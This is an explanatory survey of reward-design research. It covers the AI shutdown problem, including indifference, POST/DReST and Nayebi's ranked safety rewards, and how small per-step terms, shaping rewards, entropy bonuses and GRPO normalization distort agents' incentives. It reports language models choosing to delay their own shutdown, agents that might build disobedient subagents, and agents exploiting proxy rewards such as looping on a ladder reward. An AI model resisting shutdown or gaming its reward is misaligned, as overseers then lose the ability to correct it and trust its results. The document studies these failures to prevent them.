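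*Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference produces a weak form of obedience under certain assumptions. One is that the agent can still obey a later shutdown order, whatever it has done before. Another is that the agent leaves its overseer alert enough to give the order when needed, even though it plans as if no order will come. The first assumption can fail if the agent builds subagents that don't obey. It may do this because it isn't preparing for a shutdown order.

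How the shutdown payoff is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version in which the payoff equals the value the agent expects once it has reached a state with a shutdown button. The agent may then avoid such states. If it expects 6 after reaching the button and 7 from a route that bypasses the button, it takes the detour. The paper suggests basing the payoff on what the agent would have expected if it had avoided shutdown, which would be 7 here and would remove the reason for the detour.

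### A lack of preference that survives bonuses

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls exact indifference about shutdown a "knife edge". If either a longer or a shorter run becomes even slightly better, an indifferent agent will prefer it. Thornley proposes a different kind of lack of preference, one that small improvements don't affect.

In Thornley's example, you have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but you prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. Numerical scores can't represent these preferences, because if pistachio has the same score as both kinds of mint, the two kinds of mint must have the same score as each other. Preferences with this pattern are called incomplete, and the lack of preference between pistachio and mint is called a preferential gap. A small bonus settles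 the choice for an indifferent agent, but may not for an agent with a preferential gap.

Thornley defines preferences by behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random, in whatever proportions. Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until shutdown. A POST-agent prefers a better trajectory to a worse one of the same length but chooses at random between trajectories of different lengths. If a short trajectory were worth 5 and a long one 5.001, an indifference-based agent would always choose the long one, while a POST-agent would choose at random, even if the long one were worth 500.

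Thornley argues that choosing randomly between lengths need not make an agent as likely to resist shutdown as to allow it, because outside training an agent rarely chooses between definite lengths. It chooses between gambles in which shutdown may come early or late whatever it does. Resisting usually takes time or effort, and so leaves the agent with a worse result at each possible length. A POST-agent cares about results at a given length but not about the odds of the lengths, so it doesn't resist in these cases. Thornley calls this property Neutrality.

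Getting from POST to Neutrality requires further assumptions, mainly that an agent with no preference between two gambles won't give anything up to shift probability from one to the other. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that did so to someone who chooses to settle a decision by flipping a coin and then pays to bias the coin. The assumption is plausible for a competent agent, but there is no proof that training produces agents that satisfy it. Neutrality also doesn't cover cases where the agent gives up nothing by resisting, so the agent's behavior in those cases again depends on something else.

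### Training an agent to choose at random

Ordinary reward tends to produce predictable choices, because in a standard problem where the agent can see its full situation, some fixed policy is always among the best. Thornley and colleagues used a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST, which makes any fixed choice of length worse than a random one. The agent repeats the same task in a series of rounds, and the reward for a run falls the more often it has already chosen that length. For collecting a coin worth c in round i, the agent receives

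d^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where d is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length.

With d = 0.9 and two lengths, if the agent chooses the short run in round 1, the multiplier in round 2 is 0.95 for another short run and 1.05 for a long one. After ten short runs in a row, the multipliers are 0.59 and 1.69. The agent would do well to alternate, but it can't tell which round it is in or remember what it chose before. Its best policy is to pick each length with equal probability and then do as well as possible within that length. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward does both.

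They tested it in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. In their main example, the map held coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent stepped on a button that delayed shutdown. Agents with an ordinary reward almost always pressed the button and collected the 3. Agents trained with DReST pressed it about half the time, collecting the 3 when they did and the 2 when they didn't.

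The researchers measured randomness by entropy, which is 0 for a fixed choice between two lengths and 1 for an even split. Average entropy was 0.995 with DReST and 0.20 with the ordinary reward. The DReST agents collected 90 percent of the value available at their chosen length, compared with 94 percent for the ordinary-reward agents, and learned about as quickly.

Dividing by m removes any difference between the lengths in how much the agent can collect, but a designer may not know those amounts in advance. So the researchers also trained agents without this division, with a coin worth 1 at one length and between 0.01 and 100 at the other. Entropy stayed above 0.5, which corresponds to a split of about 89 to 11, as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. The choice is therefore robust to small bonuses, though they still affect it. Thornley's definition sets a generous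 standard, since an agent that picks the length with the more valuable coin 89 percent of the time still lacks a preference under it.

### Objections to incomplete preferences

The classic objection to incomplete preferences is the money pump. Someone with the ice cream preferences above might swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. An AI agent that noticed this danger might complete its preferences to avoid it, which would remove the protection against resisting shutdown.

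Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it. After giving up the chocolate chips, it refuses to trade down to plain mint. Some philosophers consider this irrational because the agent's choice then depends on its past. Thornley answers that an engineer only needs to know whether an agent can behave this way, and that it clearly can. This shows that incomplete preferences can be stable, but whether a trained agent would keep them is an empirical question.

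Another objection is that robustly training POST might be as hard as training an agent to share human goals, which would make it a poor backup. Defenders of POST argue that it's easier because the length of a run is simple to observe and reward. POST itself also doesn't rule out building subagents that resist shutdown, although a POST-agent wouldn't give anything up to hide them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the aim more narrowly, as removing one source of resistance, the attempt to keep running for the sake of future gains.

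### Tests on language models

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiments to neural networks and language models. An October 2026 update replaced the language-model results because the earlier ones were partly due to the order in which the prompts listed the options. The new experiments randomized that order.

In gridworlds not seen in training, agents trained with DReST had an average entropy of about 0.75 with one standard algorithm and 0.77 with another, while agents trained with the ordinary reward scored 0. The DReST agents also collected 11 and 17 percent more of the value available at their chosen length than those agents did. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing randomly kept the DReST agents from fitting the training maps too closely.

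The four language models were open and had 8 to 20 billion parameters. Each training prompt described a task, such as analyzing a dataset, and let the model choose when to be shut down and, in most cases, how good its work would be. On new tasks, entropy was between 0.65 and 0.88 after DReST training and at most 0.06 after training with an ordinary reward. An even split would have given an entropy of about 0.90. The models still chose the better work almost every time.

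A harder test was whether the models would accept worse work at either shutdown time to make a late shutdown more likely. In one prompt, the model has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown, with work that scores 3, and a 35 percent chance of a late one, with work that scores 9. It can spend time on a script that changes the chances to 25 and 75 percent but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but an agent that satisfied Neutrality would always decline because the work is worse whenever shutdown comes. The table shows how often the models chose to delay shutdown in this test and in another where the expected gain was at most 0.6 points.

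| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Low-gain test, ordinary reward | Low-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST lowered the rate in every case. Extra randomness in the answers alone doesn't explain this, because it would push the rates towards 50 percent but not below it, and Qwen3-14B's rate fell clearly below. The DReST models also still took the action 95 to 100 percent of the time when it improved their work, and only 3 to 8 percent of the time when it lowered both the expected score and the quality of the work.

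But on the main test, all four models still gave something up to delay shutdown in at least about two thirds of their answers, more often than on the low-gain test. If they had no preference about when to shut down, the size of the gain wouldn't affect their choices. DReST seems to have weakened but not removed their preference for a later shutdown.

### Ranking the task last

Instead of making an agent neutral about shutdown, designers can give it a strict preference for deferring to people. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines five rewards in order of priority:

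1. Deference is worth +1 if the agent waits for human approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. Switch access carries a penalty for any change in the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness is worth +1 if everything the agent tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution carries a penalty of up to 1 for side effects that change which future options remain open.
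5. The task itself is worth between −B and B.

Here the task, which is normally the main objective, ranks last, so it can only decide among options that are equally safe. Nayebi doesn't use a true lexicographic order, however. The agent maximizes a weighted sum with decreasing weights a₁ to a₅. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the order holds if

- a₁ > a₃ + ½a₄ + Ba₅
- a₃ > ½a₄ + Ba₅
- a₄ > (2B/s)a₅

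where s is the size of the smallest nonzero side-effect penalty. The third line is the gap condition again. The gap is s × a₄, the range of the task reward is 2B, and a₅ is its coefficient.

If B and s are both 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. But if the smallest side-effect penalty is 0.01, a₄ must be more than 200 times a₅, and a₁ must be more than 300 times a₅. As with the wage of 1.01, the weights must leave a margin for the designer's errors. With weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, Nayebi's bound allows up to a 9 percent chance of an unsafe choice if the learned total reward can be off by 0.01, even when the agent plans perfectly.

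Nayebi acknowledges that the design depends on measuring honesty, side effects and the rest accurately. Soares and colleagues had argued ten years earlier that adding penalties for deception to an agent's goals is generally unsatisfactory, because the agent then has a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. A large weight on truthfulness increases the penalty for lying as defined, but doesn't penalize misleading statements that count as true.

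The weights are much harder to set when the agent makes a series of decisions, because one unsafe act might bring rewards at every later step. Nayebi multiplies each step's reward by a discount factor γ relative to the step before. The safety margins, which are 1, 3 and 1 with the weights above, must then all exceed

2Mγ/(1 − γ)

where M is the largest total reward possible in one step. Nayebi's proof says that suitable weights exist without further measures only if γ is below one third at best. The limit is lower still once the weights also have to be in decreasing order. The most favorable ones are close to 2, 1, 1, 1 and almost 0, which make M about 5 and each margin about 1, so γ has to be below 1/11. A reward one step away would count for less than a tenth of an immediate one.

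Thornley and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 in their gridworlds. At that value, each margin would have to exceed 38M, but no margin can be larger than 2M. For such cases, Nayebi proposes capping the size of the rewards, known as clipping, to limit how much later steps can outweigh the present one.

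## Small rewards that accumulate over many steps

Any small term that an agent collects at every step adds up, as the later rewards in Nayebi's design do, so its coefficient is a poor guide to its total value.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each step. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible over time.

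### What a per-step term is worth

Suppose the agent receives λ at every step forever, with a discount factor of γ. The total is

S = λ + γλ + γ²λ + …

Everything after the first term is γ times the whole sum, so S = λ + γS, and therefore

S = λ/(1 − γ).

With λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.999, the total is 10, a thousand times the coefficient.

| Discount factor γ | Total value of 0.01 per step | Steps needed to collect half of it |
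|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 6,931 |

Designers often raise the discount factor γ to make an agent plan further ahead. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the per-step term's discounted total ten times as large, even though its coefficient is unchanged.

Now suppose the agent can also finish its task, which pays G once and ends the run. If it finishes after n steps, it gives up all the later per-step rewards, and it comes out ahead of an agent that never finishes by

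γⁿ[G − λ/(1 − γ)].

The distance n changes the size of this difference but not its sign. With G = 10 and γ = 0.999, an agent that receives 0.009 per step should finish no matter how far away the goal is, while an agent that receives 0.011 per step should never finish, even if the goal is one step away.

If every run lasts equally long, a constant per-step term adds the same amount to each run and has no effect. It matters when the agent can influence how long a run lasts. To apply the gap condition here, the designer has to compare the term's totals over whole runs, not its size at a single step.

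### The living reward in a small grid

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, shows how much a per-step reward can change an agent's route. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares wide and three high. The top right square is an exit that gives a reward of +1, and the square below it is an exit that gives −1. The second square from the left in the middle row is blocked. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. If the agent runs into a wall, it stays where it is. It receives the same reward, called the living reward here, for each step in a non-exit square, and rewards are not discounted.

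| Living reward | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Go to the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the good exit and risk slipping into the bad one |
| −0.04 | Take the long way around from the bottom row, but still run a small risk in some squares |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Never risk the bad exit |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits |

Other policies are best in the ranges that the table leaves out.

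With a living reward of exactly zero, every policy that is sure to reach the good exit eventually scores 1, however many steps it takes. A small penalty for each step breaks this tie in favor of faster policies. A penalty below 0.0221 per step has no other effect, because the agent still never risks the bad exit.

The corner square below the bad exit shows where this limit comes from. The agent can leave safely by pushing down into the wall until it slips left, which takes ten steps on average. Moving left directly takes about 1.1 steps, but the agent slips up into the bad exit one time in nine. With a living cost of 0.02 per step, the direct move saves about 0.18 in living costs but loses about 0.20 in expected reward because of that risk. Slightly above 0.0221 per step, the direct move becomes the better choice, and the living cost is no longer just a tie-breaker because it makes the agent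 accept the risk of the bad exit to save steps.

A positive living reward breaks the tie the other way. Without discounting, even 0.000001 per step adds up to more than 1 if the agent stays long enough, so it never leaves. It is careful only in the three squares from which it could slip into an exit. Gao (2021) points out in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* that every direction is safe in most of the other squares, so the agent is now indifferent about nearly everything it does.

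With discounting, the living reward has this effect only if it exceeds 1 − γ, because by the accumulation formula, staying forever is then worth more than the good exit. This threshold is 0.01 when γ = 0.99 and 0.001 when γ = 0.999.

### A car that learns to stay still

In the grid with a positive living reward, finishing is the worse option. An agent can also fail to finish when finishing is by far the best option, because it has never learned how much reward finishing gives.

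Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* is a standard test of this kind. A car starts at the bottom of a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the right-hand hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. At each step, the agent chooses a force a between −1 and 1 and receives a penalty of 0.1a². Reaching the goal on the hill earns a reward of 100 and ends the run, which otherwise stops after 999 steps.

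Without discounting, the penalty is small enough that reaching the goal always scores higher than standing still. A car that used full force for all 999 steps and arrived on the last one would lose 99.9 points and still finish 0.1 ahead. Discounting makes late arrivals less valuable. With γ = 0.99, a car at full force has to arrive within about 240 steps to do better than one that never moves. Good policies are much faster than that. Gym's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, an earlier description of the task, sets a target score of 90, which a car at full force can reach only by arriving in under 100 steps.

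Until an agent reaches the goal and receives the reward of 100, every run earns zero from the main objective. Only the action penalty distinguishes the policies it has tried, and that penalty is smallest when the agent applies no force. According to the Gym page, an agent that doesn't reach the target soon enough learns not to move, and then won't find the target anymore.

In *GEP-PG*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often this happens. They used DDPG, an algorithm that improves its policy by following the slope of its estimate of future reward and explores by adding random noise. They ran 1,000 trials with each of two kinds of noise. DDPG reached the goal within 50,000 steps in 22 percent of trials with noise on the actions and 42 percent with noise on the policy's parameters. A method that ignored the reward and tried to produce varied behavior reached the goal in about 3,800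 steps on average, usually while its policies were still essentially random.

*Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) reports that random full-force actions, each held for ten steps, reach the goal region in 72 percent of episodes, so the goal is not hard to find. This result comes from a version of the task that continues after the car reaches the goal.

Colas and colleagues plausibly blame the misleading reward, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the two methods also explore differently. DDPG can get stuck even without an action cost. In *The problem with DDPG*, Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) tested it on a task in which a single tiny step to the left earns the reward. It failed in about 1 percent of 10,000 runs, even though one action in ten was chosen at random.

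In the failed runs, before the agent found any reward, its policy had drifted to always moving right. Nothing in the task favored that direction, but adjustments to the untrained networks accidentally broke the tie. The agent later came across the reward regularly, but its estimate of future reward had become flat around its current action, so there was no slope to follow. Replacing its experience with that of a perfect policy after 20,000 steps didn't get the agent unstuck. Every run that found the reward in the first 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87 percent of those that hadn't found it within 1,600 steps.

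To tell these failures from a wrong optimum, you can score the intended behavior under the full reward, including the small term. In Mountain Car, a good drive scores over 90 and standing still scores 0, so the objective is sound and the learning has failed. It should help to explore more, or to leave out the action penalty until the car has reached the goal a few times. In the grid with a positive living reward, leaving by the good exit scores less than staying, so a better learner would only find the unwanted policy more reliably.

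### Rewarding a step on the way

Designers often add small rewards for intermediate goals, since an agent learns faster if it doesn't have to wait for the final one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how such a reward can create a wrong optimum. Their model has three states:

1. The common state pays 0. If the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
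2. The intermediate goal pays −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the final goal.
3. The final goal pays a large amount M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The main objective is the average reward per step over an endless run. The best policy always moves on. In each round, it spends an average of 1/ε steps in the common state and one step in each of the other two states, and earns M − 1. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a round takes 102 steps on average, so the policy earns about 0.97 per step. The worst policy stays at the intermediate goal and averages −1 per step.

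Suppose the designer gives the agent a proxy reward that differs from the true reward only at the intermediate goal, where it is M/20 instead of −1. In the example, staying there earns 5 per step, while a full round earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step. The agent therefore stays, which is the worst available policy under the true reward.

The small reward is a twentieth of the final reward, but the agent can collect it at every step and the final reward only once per round. Staying is best if a round takes more than 21 steps, which means ε must be below 1/19.

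Marklund and colleagues also prove a more general result about proxy rewards that mix a state's reward with its value, or how well the agent can expect to do from there. However small the share β given to value, the agent will stay at the intermediate goal if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof requires ε to be below β/3 and M to be above 9/β², so a smaller mistake in the reward requires a more extreme environment. For a share of 10 percent, ε below 1/30 and M above 900 are sufficient.

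Average reward is a strong assumption, because it makes the agent infinitely patient. With a discount factor γ, staying is best if the proxy reward is at least this fraction of M:

(1 − γ + γε)/(1 + γε)

| Chance ε of leaving the common state | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.9% | 33.8% | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 17.4% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 10.8% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 10.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

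When ε and 1 − γ are both small, the fraction is roughly their sum. The result therefore requires a slow return to the final goal and a patient agent, but the objective doesn't have to be average reward. A proxy of M/20 traps an agent with γ = 0.99 if ε is 0.01, but not if ε is 0.1. It never traps an agent with γ = 0.9. If the run ends at the final goal, ε is effectively zero and the fraction is 1 − γ, as in the grid.

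The trap also works only if the agent can collect the intermediate reward repeatedly. If the designer gave it only once per round, the agent would gain nothing extra by staying.

Such a reward can also be learned from people's choices, without anyone writing it by hand. In one of Marklund and colleagues' examples, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, although she may dislike the taste. Common methods for learning rewards from choices assume that people choose whatever is immediately most rewarding, so an assistant trained this way would conclude that she enjoys vegetables. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by what they lead to, the learned reward equals the value of each state, up to a constant. In the three-state model with ε = 0.01, this learned reward traps the agent whenever M exceeds about 1.01. However, the learned reward in this case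 confuses means and ends completely, so the result doesn't show that a slight error would also trap the agent.

The closest real case that Marklund and colleagues give is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. Other researchers had trained an agent on a learned reward, and it stayed at the top rung indefinitely. There it could collect the learned reward for the ladder again and again, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. Marklund and colleagues don't say how large that reward was. They caution that their theorem covers only the three-state model, and that learned rewards in practice are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value.

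They also suggest how an agent could come to resist shutdown. Suppose its designers want it to shut down eventually, and the learned reward gives it some credit for each step towards shutdown. The agent may then do best by staying on and repeating those steps.

### Rewards that cancel out

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) introduces a way to reward progress that avoids these traps. It first illustrates the problem with a bicycle that loses 1 per move and earns 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can go forward and back forever, gaining 1 each time. Researchers saw something similar in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20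 to 50 meters around its starting point.

The remedy is to charge for backward moves what forward moves pay. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that reflects how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns an added reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

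Over three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states in between cancel, so the sum after n moves is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as the run goes on, and the total approaches −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's score from a given starting state shifts by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

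If the run can end, the final state needs a potential of zero. Otherwise the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on when and where the run ends, and the agent can influence both.

In the three-state model, the designer could give the intermediate goal a potential of 5 and the other states a potential of zero. With γ = 0.99, the agent would receive 4.95 for arriving, lose 0.05 for each step it stayed, and lose 5 for leaving. After discounting, these amounts would sum to zero however long the agent stayed.

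The same rule shows what is wrong with a constant living reward. For potentials to give 0.01 per step with γ = 0.999, every state before the end needs a potential of −10. The final state's potential is zero, so the last move must give a reward of 10. That reward makes up for all the living rewards the agent gives up by finishing, and without it the agent has a reason to stay.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any other form of added reward changes the best policy in some environment, so no other form is safe without further knowledge of the environment. Other forms can still be harmless in a particular environment. The grid's penalty of 0.02 per step isn't based on potentials, but it only breaks ties, which anyone who knows the layout and the odds of slipping can check.

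### What potentials don't guarantee

The theorem covers which policies are best but not how quickly an agent learns them. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking each action in each state. One receives potential-based rewards on top of the ordinary ones. The other receives only the ordinary rewards, but Φ(s) is added to its initial estimates. The paper proves that if the two have the same experiences, they change their estimates by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities under nearly all the usual rules, because adding Φ(s) changes the estimates for all actions in a state equally.

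A potential is therefore an initial estimate of how good each state is. In tasks where the agent has to find a goal, estimates that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In environments without randomness, optimistic estimates keep that growth polynomial. The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy, but if the designer already knew those values, the agent would have little left to learn.

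Potential-based rewards also can't break ties in the final objective. If two routes from the same state are equally good, adding these rewards leaves them equally good. But during training, the potentials can affect which route the agent tries first, and an agent that stops exploring early may keep to that route.

### Entropy bonuses

Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a bonus for acting randomly, which keeps the agent exploring. At each step, the bonus is λ times the entropy of the agent's choice, so it is λ log n if the agent chooses evenly among n actions.

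The bonus shifts some probability to worse actions when actions differ in value, as in the earlier example with options worth 1.00 and 0.99, even though it looks neutral because it doesn't specify a preferred action. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) describes its appeal, which is that the agent gives equal probability to actions that seem equally attractive instead of settling on one arbitrarily.

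*A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (2023) explains that, over many steps, the bonus also draws the agent to states where it can act as randomly as possible, all else equal.

Suppose two corridors lead to the same reward in five steps. In the left one, only one action is available at each step. In the right one, the agent has four buttons that all do the same thing, namely move it forward. Pressing them at random earns a bonus of λ log 4 per step, or 5λ log 4 for the whole corridor. Under the best policy with an entropy bonus, the odds of choosing one option over another are e raised to the difference in their values, divided by λ. Without discounting, the odds in favor of the right corridor are therefore

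e^(5λ log 4/λ) = 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1.

Because the coefficient λ cancels out, the agent would still choose the corridor with the redundant buttons 99.9 percent of the time if λ were reduced from 0.1 to 0.000001.

Choosing evenly at each state is thus different from maximizing a bonus summed over time. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) defines a maximum-entropy policy as one that chooses evenly among the optimal actions in every state. That policy would take each corridor half the time.

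If the main reward isn't tied, the size of the bonus's weight λ matters again, but the bonus accumulates at every step, like a living reward. In an open room with four equally good moves, an entropy bonus with λ = 0.01 adds about 0.0139 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, wandering around the room forever yields a discounted total of about 13.9, which is more than a final reward of 10 that ends the run.

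*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) shows a similar problem in a task where the agent must choose whether to head toward a certain state, then take the right action there to reach the only positive reward. The entropy bonus raises the value of other routes, so the best policy with the bonus chooses the wrong route more often than the best policy without it. SAC, a popular algorithm that maximizes reward plus future entropy, learned this bias. PPO, which doesn't normally include future entropy in a state's value, learned to favor the right route. The bias remains after training has converged, so it comes from the objective rather than from a failure to explore.

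*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes rewarding the agent for variety in the states its next step leads to, instead of variety in its actions. Four buttons with the same effect then count as one, so the right corridor loses its advantage. The agent would still be drawn to the open room, where four moves lead to four different places.

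## How reward normalization enlarges small terms in language-model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model writes a response to a prompt, a checking program or another model scores it, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. In an ordinary weighted sum, giving a tie-breaking term a smaller coefficient shrinks the score differences it creates, even if the choice stays the same. One of the most widely used training methods rescales the rewards before the model learns from them, which undoes this shrinking.

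The method is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and each response i receives a reward rᵢ. The training program then calculates its group-normalized advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage raises the probability of the response's tokens (words and word fragments), and a negative one lowers it. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well the model usually does on a prompt. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which avoids training that network. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all prompts on the same scale, so one learning rate works for rewards of very different sizes.

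Most versions also limit how much the model changes. Clipping removes the incentive to raise or lower a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20 percent, within a round of updates. A KL penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before training.

### Two groups of four

Suppose a checking program scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0, and the designer adds 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 to the scores of responses 1 to 4 in each group, perhaps to favor brevity. All four answers are correct in the first group, while responses 2 and 4 are wrong in the second.

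| Response | Added amount | Reward, all correct | Advantage, all correct | Reward, two wrong | Advantage, two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | −1.342 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.001 | −0.447 | 0.001 | −1.002 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 1.002 | 0.447 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 1.003 | 1.342 | 0.003 | −0.998 |

Without the added amounts, every advantage in the all-correct group would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from it. With them, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.0011, so a response 0.0015 above average gets an advantage of 1.34. Amounts a hundred times larger or smaller would give the same four advantages, because the numerator and the denominator would change by the same factor. In the mixed group, the added amounts shift the advantages by only 0.002 from 1 and −1.

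This term easily meets the gap condition. Its range is 0.003 and the gap between a correct and a wrong answer is 1, so no wrong answer can outscore a correct one. But after normalization, response 1 in the all-correct group gets −1.34, while the wrong answers in the mixed group get about −1.00. Training therefore pushes harder against a correct answer with a low tie-breaking score than against a wrong answer.

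### Where the coefficient goes

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, worked out when the coefficient cancels. They trained small models without an answer key. For each question, the model wrote eight responses, and the most common final answer counted as correct. The reward was

R = 2g − 1 + λb

where g is 1 if the response agrees with the majority and 0 if it doesn't. For responses that agree, b is an auxiliary score minus the average score of all such responses, limited to between −0.5 and 0.5. For the rest, b is zero. With λ = 0.1, the auxiliary term can change a reward by at most 0.05, so agreeing responses get at least 0.95 and the others get −1.

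In a unanimous group, g is always 1. If b̄ is the average of the b values and s their standard deviation, the average reward is 1 + λb̄ and the standard deviation of the rewards is λs. The program also adds a tiny number ε, the numerical stabilizer, to the denominator so that it never divides by zero. The advantage is then

A = λ(b − b̄) / (λs + ε) = (b − b̄) / (s + ε/λ).

The coefficient λ appears only in the term ε/λ. Gwak and Ritter set ε to 0.000001, so this term is negligible unless λ is also tiny. The next table shows the largest advantage in a unanimous group of four when the added amounts are 0, λ, 2λ and 3λ. It uses their version of the standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size and so gives 1.16 where the earlier table has 1.34.

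| Coefficient λ | Largest advantage |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.162 |
| 0.001 | 1.161 |
| 0.000001 | 0.655 |
| 0.000000001 | 0.0015 |

Cutting the coefficient λ from 0.1 to 0.001 would barely change the advantages in these groups. A larger stabilizer ε would keep the coefficient from cancelling. With λ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the largest advantage in the all-correct group would be about 0.015, while correct answers in the mixed group would still get about 0.74.

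In mixed groups the coefficient generally doesn't cancel, because the difference between agreeing and disagreeing responses dominates the standard deviation. Gwak and Ritter also caution that how much the model changes depends on the gradients, the clipping and the KL penalty as well as the size of the advantage. Even if all eight responses in a unanimous group share a mistake, the auxiliary term still favors some of them over others.

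### How much the auxiliary signal contributed

Gwak and Ritter tested two auxiliary scores. One rewards confidence, measured by how far the probabilities of the model's 25 most likely tokens are from equal. The other, UID-Conj, rewards responses in which the model's uncertainty varies a lot overall but changes smoothly from one part to the next. As a control, they trained a model with random numbers as the auxiliary score.

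They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They tested it on the same problems and three other mathematics and science benchmarks, with five responses per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | AIME 2026 | Average of the other three | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.00 | 24.55 | 25.91 |
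| Majority reward only | 30.67 | 23.79 | 25.51 |
| Plus random scores | 32.67 | 23.78 | 26.00 |
| Plus confidence | 34.00 | 25.38 | 27.54 |
| Plus UID-Conj | 35.33 | 25.01 | 27.59 |

UID-Conj beat the majority reward alone by 2.08 points on the four benchmarks, and random scores beat it by about a quarter as much. But the samples are small. On AIME, UID-Conj and random scores differ by 4 correct responses out of 150.

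For the three benchmarks not used in training, Gwak and Ritter calculated 95 percent confidence intervals. UID-Conj scored 1.22 points higher than the majority reward alone, with an interval from −0.25 to 2.85, and 1.23 points higher than random scores, with an interval from −0.06 to 2.54. Both intervals include zero, and they don't account for chance variation between training runs. With a larger model, Qwen3-4B, UID-Conj and the majority reward alone had the same four-benchmark average.

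Training with random scores worked as well as training with UID-Conj on CriticBench, which tests whether a model can spot wrong answers. Both models judged 68.00 percent of answers correctly, compared with 66.76 percent after training on the majority reward alone. On that test, some variation within unanimous groups may have been enough to produce the gain. Random scores are an imperfect control because their spread differs from that of the real scores, so Gwak and Ritter also tried shuffling the real scores among agreeing responses.

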